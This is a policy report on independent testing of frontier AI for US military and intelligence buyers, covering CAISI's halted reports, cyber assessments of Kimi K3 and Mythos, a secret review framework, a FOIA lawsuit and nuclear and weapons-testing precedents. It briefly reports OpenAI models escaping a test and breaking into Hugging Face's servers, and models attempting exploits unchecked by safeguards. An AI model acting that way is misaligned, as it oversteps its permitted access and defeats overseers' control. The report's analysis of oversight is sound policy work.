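A military buyer wants to know whether a model works for its own staff and whether the supplier can change it or switch it off. The Pentagon mostly examined Claude Gov, a version for national-security users. Its only real-time safeguard assigns risk scores to prompts. The safeguard cannot block an answer, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The public version has filters that can intervene. One can therefore infer little from success in the Pentagon's tests about how well the public version resists criminals, or from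 UK AISI's attacks on the public safeguards about how Claude Gov would behave in a headquarters.

The disagreement over refusals arose in practice in 2025, when the public version of Anthropic's model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners arranged access better suited to the agency's expertise, but government lawyers still repeatedly cited the incident against the company.

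The two testers can even draw opposite conclusions from whether Anthropic can switch a model off. The Pentagon should be reassured that Anthropic cannot disable a copy on a military network. But if a foreign spy stole that copy, Anthropic could not disable it either, and the spy would have a model with very few safeguards.

### Directive 3000.09 and the missing military test

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and its last known update was in 2023. According to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, it sets requirements for testing such weapons and for ensuring that people can intervene if one behaves in unintended ways. Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Anthropic's contractual ban on autonomous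 warfare was therefore much stricter than the Pentagon's rule.

The directive was also written with missiles and drones in mind. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive contains no specific testing procedures for AI. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that the directive should cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the weapon that fires. A language model that recommends targets to an officer could greatly affect who gets killed without ever controlling a weapon.

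The White House told Hegseth to issue a new version within 90 days of 5 June, or by early September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether he met the deadline. Shanahan thought three months was enough for modest changes but too short for a thorough rewrite. He supported faster adoption but warned that speed without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

A better directive would still mostly cover how the Pentagon tests weapons for its own use, so the public would not learn from it how much a frontier model could help another army. UK AISI and CAISI have apparently published no tests of conventional military uplift, though the Pentagon may have run some in secret.

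A test of this kind would be fairly simple to design. Forty officers could each plan the same fictional operation, half of them with a model and half without, and graders could mark the plans without knowing which officers had used the model. Suppose the officers with the model finished in six hours instead of ten, but three of their 20 plans put a hospital on the target list, compared with one of the other 20. A buyer would learn that the model saved time and might have made a grave mistake more common, although 20 plans per group would be too few to be sure. A safety tester would learn roughly how much faster a hostile army could plan an attack. The result would also be relevant to Amodei's warning about reliability, which the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over for months without public test results.

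## The June 2026 halt to public US test reports and the attempts to reopen them

CAISI published reports on a few of the models it tested until June 2026, when the White House reportedly told it to stop. In August the administration finished its rules for reviewing new models before release and kept those secret too. Two members of Congress have written letters about the secrecy, and a non-profit group has sued. So far the lawsuit has produced only 132 pages, almost entirely redacted, and a list of documents that the government refuses to release.

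### The reported instruction to CAISI

The Wall Street Journal first reported the pause on 9 June. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources told the newspaper that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons. CAISI would apparently keep testing models and working with other agencies.

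White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied this, telling the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Nobody has published the instruction, so outsiders do not know whether it was in writing, whether it covered Chinese models or when it would end. Later accounts add little. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed another outlet's report, and the members of Congress who complained also relied on the press.

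The pause should have been short if it was to last only while officials carried out the order. The White House said it had completed the testing framework by the August deadline, but on 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". The administration could argue that the condition for ending the pause had not yet been met, because a White House official had said in September that work with industry on putting the framework into practice was continuing.

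Besides fear of misuse, a contest between offices may also have motivated the halt. The Journal described the executive order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials believed it assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing. The halt also suited the NSA, which was using Mythos and had just gained its role in classified benchmarking, but no one has reported that the NSA asked for it.

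### CAISI's reports before and after

CAISI's public reports contained enough detail to be useful. Its test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, covered hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. CAISI (2026) combined results from several benchmarks to estimate how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged behind the best models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published after the reported halt, is 21 pages long.

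| Model | Date | Before or after the halt | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek models | Published 30 September 2025 | Before | Weaknesses in accuracy, security and cost |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Tested November 2025 | Before | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Published 1 May 2026 | Before | About eight months behind the frontier |
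| GLM-5.2 | Completed 8 July 2026 | After | Similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older |
| Kimi K3, with UK AISI | July 2026 | After | Able to attack small, weakly defended networks |
| Any American model | None known | Neither | No full report under CAISI's name |

In late 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, published joint reports with UK AISI on their tests of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The American body therefore stopped publishing full reports on American models well before the June 2026 halt, around the time of the change of administration.

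CAISI had not published most of its evaluations when Cairncross and his colleagues reportedly intervened, so some accounts exaggerate what the public lost. In May, NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than forty evaluations. By then CAISI had published only three of the reports in the table, or five with the two joint reports from 2024, which is about one in eight. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) nevertheless credits CAISI with a "public track record of more than forty evaluations".

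### How the Kimi K3 test worked

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment focused on hacking.

In one part, the testers checked whether models could build a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, in each of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 managed none, while leading American models succeeded in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. With a score of 0 out of 41, the true success rate on tasks of this kind could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. The American score was 49%, so the gap is much too large to be luck.

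The testers also tested Kimi K3 on the simulated 32-step corporate network attack that UK AISI had used to test Mythos Preview. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, vulnerable business networks on its own once someone had directed it to and given it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks during the tests.

CAISI compared these results with its own record of Chinese and American models since early 2025, using a rating scale like the one for chess players. Both countries' models were improving, but the Chinese ones were behind. Although the report was about a Chinese model, it also included a hazard finding about American models, which were much better at building exploits. CAISI published it about six weeks after the reported halt.

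### Hazard or nationality

Because the most capable models are American, a rule against publishing dangerous results would have much the same effect as a rule against publishing results on American models. The exceptions help distinguish the two rules.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. It published a full report on GLM-5.2 but none on Opus 4.6. If CAISI's reason for not publishing was the danger, it should have been at least as careful with GLM-5.2. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and try to remove its safeguards, whereas Anthropic can monitor Opus 4.6 and cut off abusive users.

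CAISI also appears to have stopped publishing some findings that would not help hackers. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan told it to study whether Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". By August, according to press reports cited by Representative Ro Khanna, CAISI had dropped this subject from its public reports on Chinese models.

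The published record fits selection by nationality better than selection by hazard, and the Action Plan shows that publicity about Chinese models was official policy before the halt. But differences in access could also explain the record. CAISI could examine the Chinese models in the table without their developers' cooperation because their weights were open or about to be. American developers lend it unreleased models voluntarily and might refuse if a bad report could follow. A CAISI report on an American model already on sale would help distinguish between these explanations, because any customer can test such a model.

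The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on the goodwill of the same companies and still publishes results for their models, which weakens the access explanation. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reposts a summary of one such report. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks and completed a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Americans could read these British government results on a model that their own government had reportedly tested too. AISI has also published comparisons of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models.

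Whatever the reason, the US government publishes the least about American models, which its armed forces and intelligence agencies want, and the most about Chinese models, which the Pentagon is unlikely to buy. Readers can therefore check CAISI's work mainly where no military customer has a stake in the result.

### The framework that companies could not copy

Executive Order 14409 required secrecy only for the cyber benchmark, not for the voluntary framework. On 3 August, a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete but that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The complaint in the later lawsuit quotes this remark.

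The next day officials went through the framework with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details and that the order did not require publication. The companies had marked up a draft but did not get a copy of the final text to keep, and officials at the August meeting did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios.

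Most public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended these meetings. They told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, without clearly defining either quality. Various officials, rather than a single office, take part in each review. Companies should preferably submit a version close to the one they plan to release. This is sensible because late training can change a model's behaviour enough to make an earlier test misleading.

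The framework reportedly restricts employees' access to a model during the 30-day review and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it. These rules could help with the conflict inside the NSA, because the logs might show whether an operator had used an unreleased model against a foreign network. The logs would be a check on the agency only if someone outside its chain of command could read them, and the public does not know whether anyone can.

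Axios found that the framework has no procedure for publicly reporting harm that models cause before release. The omission stood out after July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Secrecy about the rules can also favour the companies that know them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that critics feared the government was quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. A small developer cannot prepare for a review whose conditions it has never seen, and a power company cannot work out how to become a "trusted partner" with early access.

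CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unreleased on 10 September. The government refused in writing to release it at the end of October, and there has been no sign of its release since.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit group, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) also asked for an index of anything the agencies withheld and for any parts they could safely release. The agencies produced nothing within three weeks, so the group sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked the court to order a response by the end of September, arguing that each new model would go through the review before the public could see the rules.

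The White House science office soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that nearly everything of interest was blacked out, apart from the names of two officials. Later in September the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The government still did not release the documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October Cairncross's office, answering for all four agencies, withheld all 30 records it had found.

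Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the most useful account of the refusal and is based on the government's letter and index. The index groups the records as follows.

| Record | Pages | Legal grounds for withholding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, internal advice |
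| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal advice |
| 28 messages to developers about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same statute, commercial confidentiality |

The records remain secret, but the index shows that the earliest message about trusted partners dates from 25 June, more than five weeks before the framework. So officials were deciding who could have early access to a powerful model before they had finished writing the rules for doing so. This fits the allegation in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted.

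The group had also asked for records that identify the legal authority for the programme. The government cited the draft order, which contains a discussion with Justice Department lawyers about legal authority. If the search was complete, the four agencies had no other record that met this request.

By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the withholdings. If Protect Democracy wins, the rules and perhaps the partners' names would be released, but no test results. Its complaint expressly leaves out the classified benchmark and threshold, and it sued neither the NSA nor NIST, CAISI's parent. This was sensible because a narrow request for unclassified rules is much more likely to succeed than a demand for the NSA's scores. However, the case cannot establish whether a military customer influenced a test.

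### What a judge can do about classified records

Exemption 1 of the US Freedom of Information Act covers national-security secrets. To use it, an agency must show that an executive order on classification allows officials to keep this kind of information secret, and that they have classified it properly. Officials do not then have to weigh the public interest in disclosure, whereas British officials do under their general national-security exemption.

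In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges could not review a classification decision. Congress changed the law the following year, overriding President Ford's veto. Judges now decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, and they may read the disputed record in private. The agency has the burden of proof and must release any part of the record that it can reasonably separate from the secret part.

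The government usually wins. A senior official describes the likely harm in a sworn statement, and courts in Washington give that statement substantial weight. They generally accept a "logical or plausible" explanation unless other evidence contradicts it or suggests bad faith. Judges often see no need to read the records, and they are reluctant to overrule an intelligence official's prediction about what an enemy could learn.

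Protect Democracy has better arguments for the framework's release than most requesters have. An official described the framework as unclassified in August, but in October the government claimed Exemption 1 for it and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The official may have been wrong, only part of the text may be classified, or the government may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, permits the government to classify a document even after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part and the government has not already made the information public.

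An anonymous remark to a reporter probably does not count as an official disclosure, but the judge could reasonably ask for a sworn explanation of the change or read the seven pages. The claim would be hard to defend if company employees without security clearances had read the whole document on 4 August.

The government's other grounds for withholding the framework look weaker, though they could still succeed. It relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical warnings and defensive measures that companies share with the government. The framework is a procedure that officials wrote themselves, so the Act does not obviously cover it. The exemption for internal advice mainly protects discussion before a decision, but the framework is finished and officials have shown it to outsiders. Commercial confidentiality is a stronger argument for withholding the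 messages about partners, because the government says the partners' names come from developers' confidential customer lists.

### Letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and supported the effort to protect critical networks. He asked officials to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued mainly that CAISI, through its reports, helps American researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

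The GLM-5.2 report came out 12 days later, and the Kimi K3 assessment later in July. They partly met Budd's request, but there is no evidence that his letter caused them, and CAISI may have already planned both. No new report on an American model followed.

Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked for the specific justification for blocking CAISI's reports and removing details of its testing agreements from the web. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and set a deadline of 1 September.

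It is unclear whether either man received a reply, and full reports on American models had not resumed by November. As a member of the minority party, Khanna cannot issue a subpoena on his own. Budd's party controls the Senate, but he asked for a policy change, not documents. Their letters show that the objection to the halt is bipartisan. Both men emphasised competition with China, so an administration that kept publishing on Chinese models could claim to have answered much of their concern without reporting on the American models its own agencies use.

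A public hearing would put more pressure on the officials. Cairncross and Kratsios hold posts that require Senate confirmation, and a committee could ask them under oath who ordered the halt and whether the NSA was involved. They could decline to discuss classified results in public, but they would have little basis for calling the existence of an instruction to CAISI a military secret.

A bill by Senator Mark Warner would make the NSA's review mandatory and punish developers that avoid it, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The bill would give the NSA more power over developers but would not necessarily make its tests more public.

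### Committees and auditors with clearances

Congress's two intelligence committees can learn much more than the public. The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The NSA's use of Mythos to examine foreign networks clearly qualifies. Benchmarking a commercial model for a programme that the Treasury helps to run is less obviously an intelligence activity, but the committees could use their control over the NSA's budget and operations to demand information about it. The armed services committees also oversee the NSA because it is part of the Defense Department.

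Protect Democracy alleged in its September complaint that Congress had not seen the review framework. It is unclear whether officials have briefed any committee privately since. A classified briefing can help correct a mistake without giving outsiders a reason to trust the test, because members usually cannot tell the public what they heard. In some ways the American committees are still better placed than Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which may have no clear right to examine UK AISI.

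The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, could check whether agencies have separated testing from operational use and publish an unclassified version of its report. It has audited classified weapons programmes before. Its powers over intelligence are weaker, because it cannot sue to obtain records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence, but the NSA could still choose to give the auditors access.

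Inspectors general, the auditors inside each department, have more direct access to the evidence. The NSA's inspector general could compare the access logs for an unreleased model with the agency's operations, and Commerce's could investigate what Cairncross told CAISI. But the president can remove them, and Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general along with many others in January 2025. The defence secretary can also stop some of that department's audits on national-security grounds, though the law requires Congress to be told. It is unclear whether the GAO or any inspector general has opened an inquiry into these tests.

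### What secrecy needs to cover

There is a good case for keeping parts of a cyber test secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that attackers could use a detailed benchmark to judge and improve their own systems. Working exploits are even more sensitive, since anyone could use them until the owners of the affected software patch it.

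These reasons apply much more to methods, questions and exploits than to whether and when the government tested a model, what the test covered (hacking but not biology, for example), or which agency supplied the testers. An attacker would gain little from those facts, but they would help outsiders judge the test's independence.

A verdict on a named model is harder to classify in this way, because a series of verdicts can reveal a secret threshold. Suppose four models score 40, 55, 60 and 72 on a public hacking test, and the government announces that only the last two are covered. If the secret benchmark ranks the models in the same order, the threshold lies between 55 and 60. A developer could then try to keep its next model just below the threshold.

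That objection to publishing each verdict immediately is fair, but developers in the programme can already ask whether their own models are covered. Officials could limit what outsiders learn by delaying publication by several months or publishing only yearly totals. Totals would not show a customer whether a particular model was safe, but they would at least show whether the programme was finding any problems.

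Confidentiality may also persuade companies to cooperate. Without it, a developer that fears embarrassment might withhold a model or remove its most revealing features before a government test. UK AISI's continued access and the companies' conduct after the Hugging Face attack suggest that this risk is manageable. OpenAI published a 37-page account within about six weeks, according to Protect Democracy's complaint. OpenAI also invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and reported that roughly 700 AI agents had taken part. The public learned far more about this attack than about any of the government's secret tests.

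## Earlier separations of tester from buyer in nuclear safety and weapons testing

Long before frontier models existed, Congress had to deal with officials who judged their own projects. In 1974 it split an agency in two, in 1983 it put an independent director of weapons testing inside the Pentagon, and in 1988 it set up a board of outside experts to watch the nuclear weapons sites. All three bodies still exist, but the director's office and the board have lost much of their capacity since the start of 2025.

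### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the American nuclear weapons programme from the army in 1947. A 1954 law allowed private companies to own reactors and gave the AEC the added jobs of encouraging nuclear power and making sure it was safe.

The conflict between those jobs became public in a dispute over emergency core cooling, the system that floods a reactor with water if a broken pipe drains it. If the system fails, the fuel can melt. Around the end of 1970, engineers in Idaho tested the system on a small model with a core nine inches long. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of the water ran out through the break.

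The AEC issued interim safety criteria in June 1971 and kept licensing reactors. Critics led by the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the criteria at a public hearing that began in January 1972 and lasted about a year and a half. Engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the criteria, and internal documents revealed similar doubts among its regulatory staff. The regulatory staff also depended on the AEC's reactor development division for safety research. That division's main priority was building a new type of reactor, so the people promoting reactors controlled the funding for experiments that could have embarrassed them.

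In December 1973 the AEC tightened the criteria, lowering the maximum temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Larger tests that began in late 1978 went better than the critics had feared, so the AEC may have been roughly right about the equipment. But it had licensed reactors before it had that evidence, and its two roles gave the public good reason to doubt its assurances.

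The House approved the final version of the Energy Reorganization Act by 372 votes to 1, and President Ford signed it in October 1974. The following January, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while a separate agency took over research, promotion and nuclear weapons. That second agency became part of the new Energy Department in 1977.

Congress barely had to deal with secrecy in this split because most power reactor engineering was already public. Critics could read the test results and cross-examine the people who had produced them. The weapons programme kept its Restricted Data and, like the plants that made weapons materials, remained outside the NRC's authority. The operators of those sites continued to judge their own safety.

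The new regulator, the NRC, could refuse or suspend a reactor's licence, but it was slow to become strict. Many of its staff came straight from the AEC, and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island a presidential commission found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The companies still influenced the regulator even though it was now separate from the government's promoter of nuclear power.

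Political pressure on the NRC has also grown. In June 2025 President Trump removed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had no legal cause to do so. The commission was back to five members that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Commission Gains Fifth Member With Weaver Confirmation* (2025). Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees the NRC, said the commissioners would have to resist pressure from the administration.

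### The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation

The problem in weapons testing was closer to the one in AI, because the army, navy and air force tested weapons they wanted to buy. Congress acted after scandals that included M16 rifle malfunctions in Vietnam and test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published in August. The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use the weapons under realistic combat conditions.

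Congress let the services keep running the tests but appointed a civilian director to oversee them. Under the current law, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president chooses the director without regard to party, and the Senate must confirm the choice. The president can remove the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can speak to the defence secretary without anyone's approval. The director can also send observers to tests and see any Pentagon record the director considers necessary for the job.

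The office's main leverage comes from the timing of its reports. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the director to approve the test plan for a major weapons programme in writing, including its planned funding, before operational testing starts. The service then carries out the tests and pays for them from the weapon's own budget. The manufacturer's employees may not help conduct them, except in tasks they would also perform in combat.

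Afterwards the director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon cannot decide to go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches, until the defence secretary and the congressional defence committees have that report. The committees must receive the same text as the secretary, who can attach comments but cannot edit it.

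The report does not have to be favourable. As CNN reported, the office has no legal power to shut a programme down. It can delay one by refusing to approve a test plan, and a bad report gives Congress a reason to withhold money. The Pentagon can also get round the timing rule by starting to use a weapon before the full-production decision, in which case the director has to report as soon as practicable afterwards.

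The director can send Congress a secret annual report but must then supply an unclassified one at the same time. In 2022 Congress added that this version must also be free of "controlled unclassified" restrictions, a label that agencies put on sensitive material that is not secret. During the Biden administration the Pentagon had tried to put that label on the reports and had given up after a public backlash, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*

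The office disagreed with a buyer over the MV-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. In autumn 2000 the navy was close to approving full production for the Marine Corps. A crash that April had killed 19 Marines, but the navy's testers judged the aircraft effective and suitable. On 17 November the office's director, Philip Coyle, agreed that it was effective but found it unsuitable, mainly because it was unreliable and hard to maintain.

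Another crash in December killed four Marines, and the Pentagon postponed its decision on full production. It gave approval only in September 2005, after engineers had changed the design and the aircraft had completed a second round of operational tests. The December crash probably did more than Coyle's report to delay the programme. But Coyle had put his disagreement in writing before the crash, and the law ensured that Congress would see it.

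### The testing office after the 2025 cuts

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. In his memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

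Published counts of the original staff differ. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reported 94 employees, while the letter from Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross cites 126 authorised civilian posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Its breakdown by unit adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026.

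By that count, the office has therefore regained about a quarter of the posts it lost, which accounts that stop at 30 leave out. The recovery was uneven. The team that assesses cyber security had nine posts, compared with ten before the cuts, while the land warfare team had five, compared with 19.

The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had ended or merged, but officials decided that others no longer needed oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). An earlier letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office listed the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, one of the army's highest priorities, among the programmes that the office had dropped from operational-test oversight. Cuts like these can reduce oversight of the purchases a buyer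 wants most.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, including some in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the Pentagon had stopped a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the data. The office also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee secret programmes. The director still had the legal right to see every record, but staff need a secure room and a working database to use that right.

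Some evidence supports Hegseth's case for the cuts. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and former officials told Defense One that safety might not suffer even if the office's second opinions got worse. The Pentagon denied to CNN that it was trying to protect Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system, from scrutiny. According to Warren and Norcross, the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the cuts by May 2026.

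Congress responded in December 2025 by requiring the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties, and by authorising the office to hire help from federally funded research and development centres. The administration then proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds for 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft.

DOT&E still produced its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which was signed by an acting director and appeared in March, after the legal deadline of 31 January. By the end of July the office had removed all its public annual reports from its website, and readers needed a military access card to see them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which summarises a Bloomberg article, says the new director, Amy Henninger,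 ordered the change.

Officials argued that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into a profile of American weaknesses. This resembles the government's argument in the *Progressive* case. It deserves some weight for future reports but is a poor reason to withdraw old ones that anyone could have copied years ago. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that the files still opened from their old addresses on 17 August, and it posted its own copies (POGO).

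The Pentagon had taken the reports off the web once before, in the years after the September 2001 attacks. Tom Christie, who ran the office at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that "the thinking was, why advertise that our weapons don't work". He wanted the reports back online and pointed out that the law already allowed a separate secret version for anything too sensitive to publish.

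### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The 1974 split left the nuclear weapons sites to regulate themselves. Congress partly filled that gap in September 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), an Energy Department presentation, attributes the decision to growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public. The law left regulation with the department. It describes the energy secretary as "operator and regulator" of the sites and makes the board an independent adviser to the secretary (U.S. Code).

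The board should have five members, all civilian experts in nuclear safety, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. They serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. They can examine the design of a new weapons plant and watch its construction but cannot stop it, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §2286a*. They do not judge the safety of the weapons themselves, although they may see secret weapons information they need for their work.

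The board's strongest tool is a formal recommendation. It first sends a draft to the energy secretary, who has 30 days to comment (PolicyRisk's *§2286d Board Recommendations*). The board then issues the final text and publishes it, except for any classified information. The secretary must publicly accept or reject it. A secretary who finds a recommendation impractical because of the budget or the needs of the weapons stockpile must report this to the president and congressional committees. If the danger is urgent, the board also writes to the president, who makes the final decision (PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §2286d*).

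This procedure lets people without clearances learn that cleared experts disagree with the department, and usually what they disagree about.

In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that restricted what the board could see. Congress responded in 2019 by changing the board's right from "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access", regardless of the hazard category the department had assigned to a site (U.S. Code's *§ 2286d. Board recommendations* (2023)).

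The board's shortage of members has been a much greater weakness. It needs three members for a quorum, and it fell to two when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in early 2025, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). The acting chair's term ended that October. A 2019 law had barred members from staying past their terms in most cases (GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025)). That left Patricia Lee, whose own term ends in October 2027, as the only member (Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025)).

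By around January 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) had gone a year without a quorum and could offer only nonbinding advice, according to The Spokesman-Review. In practice, it lost the power to issue formal recommendations, which the Energy Department had to answer publicly but never had to follow. The DNFSB's *Press Releases* page listed no new appointment as of April 2026.

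The board's staff still inspect the sites, and in October 2025 the board sent the department a report on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos (Shetty 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). Before he left, the acting chair gave senior staff limited powers, including the power to demand reports from the department (Exchange Monitor). Earlier reviews had also found internal troubles, with bad relationships among the board's members making it less effective (GAO).

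### Five features compared

| Feature | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment and removal | Five members with fixed terms; the law lists grounds for removal | One civilian; the president can remove the director but must explain why | Five members with fixed terms; three needed for a quorum |
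| Budget | Its own, mostly from fees that licence holders pay | Part of the Pentagon's budget; each weapon's budget pays for its tests | Its own, from Congress |
| Access to secret material | What it needs for licensing, but not the weapons programme | Any Pentagon record the director considers necessary | Weapons sites, and weapons information it needs |
| Duty to report | Serious safety events, to Congress | A report before full production, and one every year | A yearly report on safety at the sites, including unsolved problems |
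| Power to stop | Can refuse or suspend a licence | Can delay a programme by refusing its test plan | None |

Duties specified in law have survived pressure best. Hegseth aimed his cuts at "non-statutory" functions, so the director must still report before full production. Oversight is weakest for programmes that the law does not name. Staff told GAO that the services might move weapons onto a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition", to avoid some tests. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on that route, according to Warren and Norcross.

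A vague duty offered much less protection. The law already required the director to have "sufficient professional staff" when Hegseth cut that staff. Hegseth could argue that 30 people were sufficient, and nobody outside the Pentagon could overrule him.

Appointments and staffing have fared worst, because they need a president or a secretary to keep acting. Trump weakened the safety board by not replacing members when their terms ran out, so he did not have to remove anyone or ask Congress to repeal anything. The testing office avoided that failure because an acting director can sign a report alone. But a single official is easier than a board of five to replace with someone more agreeable.

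Legal access to secret material has survived in all three cases, and Congress strengthened it for the safety board. Public disclosure has been less secure. The public lost the website, which Section 139 does not mention, though the section does require an unclassified report for Congress.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

These institutions work slowly, and frontier models change within months. The Osprey took almost five years to go from Coyle's unfavourable report to full production. Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 within four months. The energy secretary has 30 days to comment on a draft recommendation, which would use up the government's whole early-access period under Executive Order 14409.

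Congress can require a report from the testing office before the Pentagon commits most of the money for a weapon, because production after the first batches takes a factory and years of spending. Software has no equivalent stage, since another copy of a trained model costs almost nothing. Officials could ask for a report before they connect a model to a classified network, but they would have to decide how large an update requires a new report.

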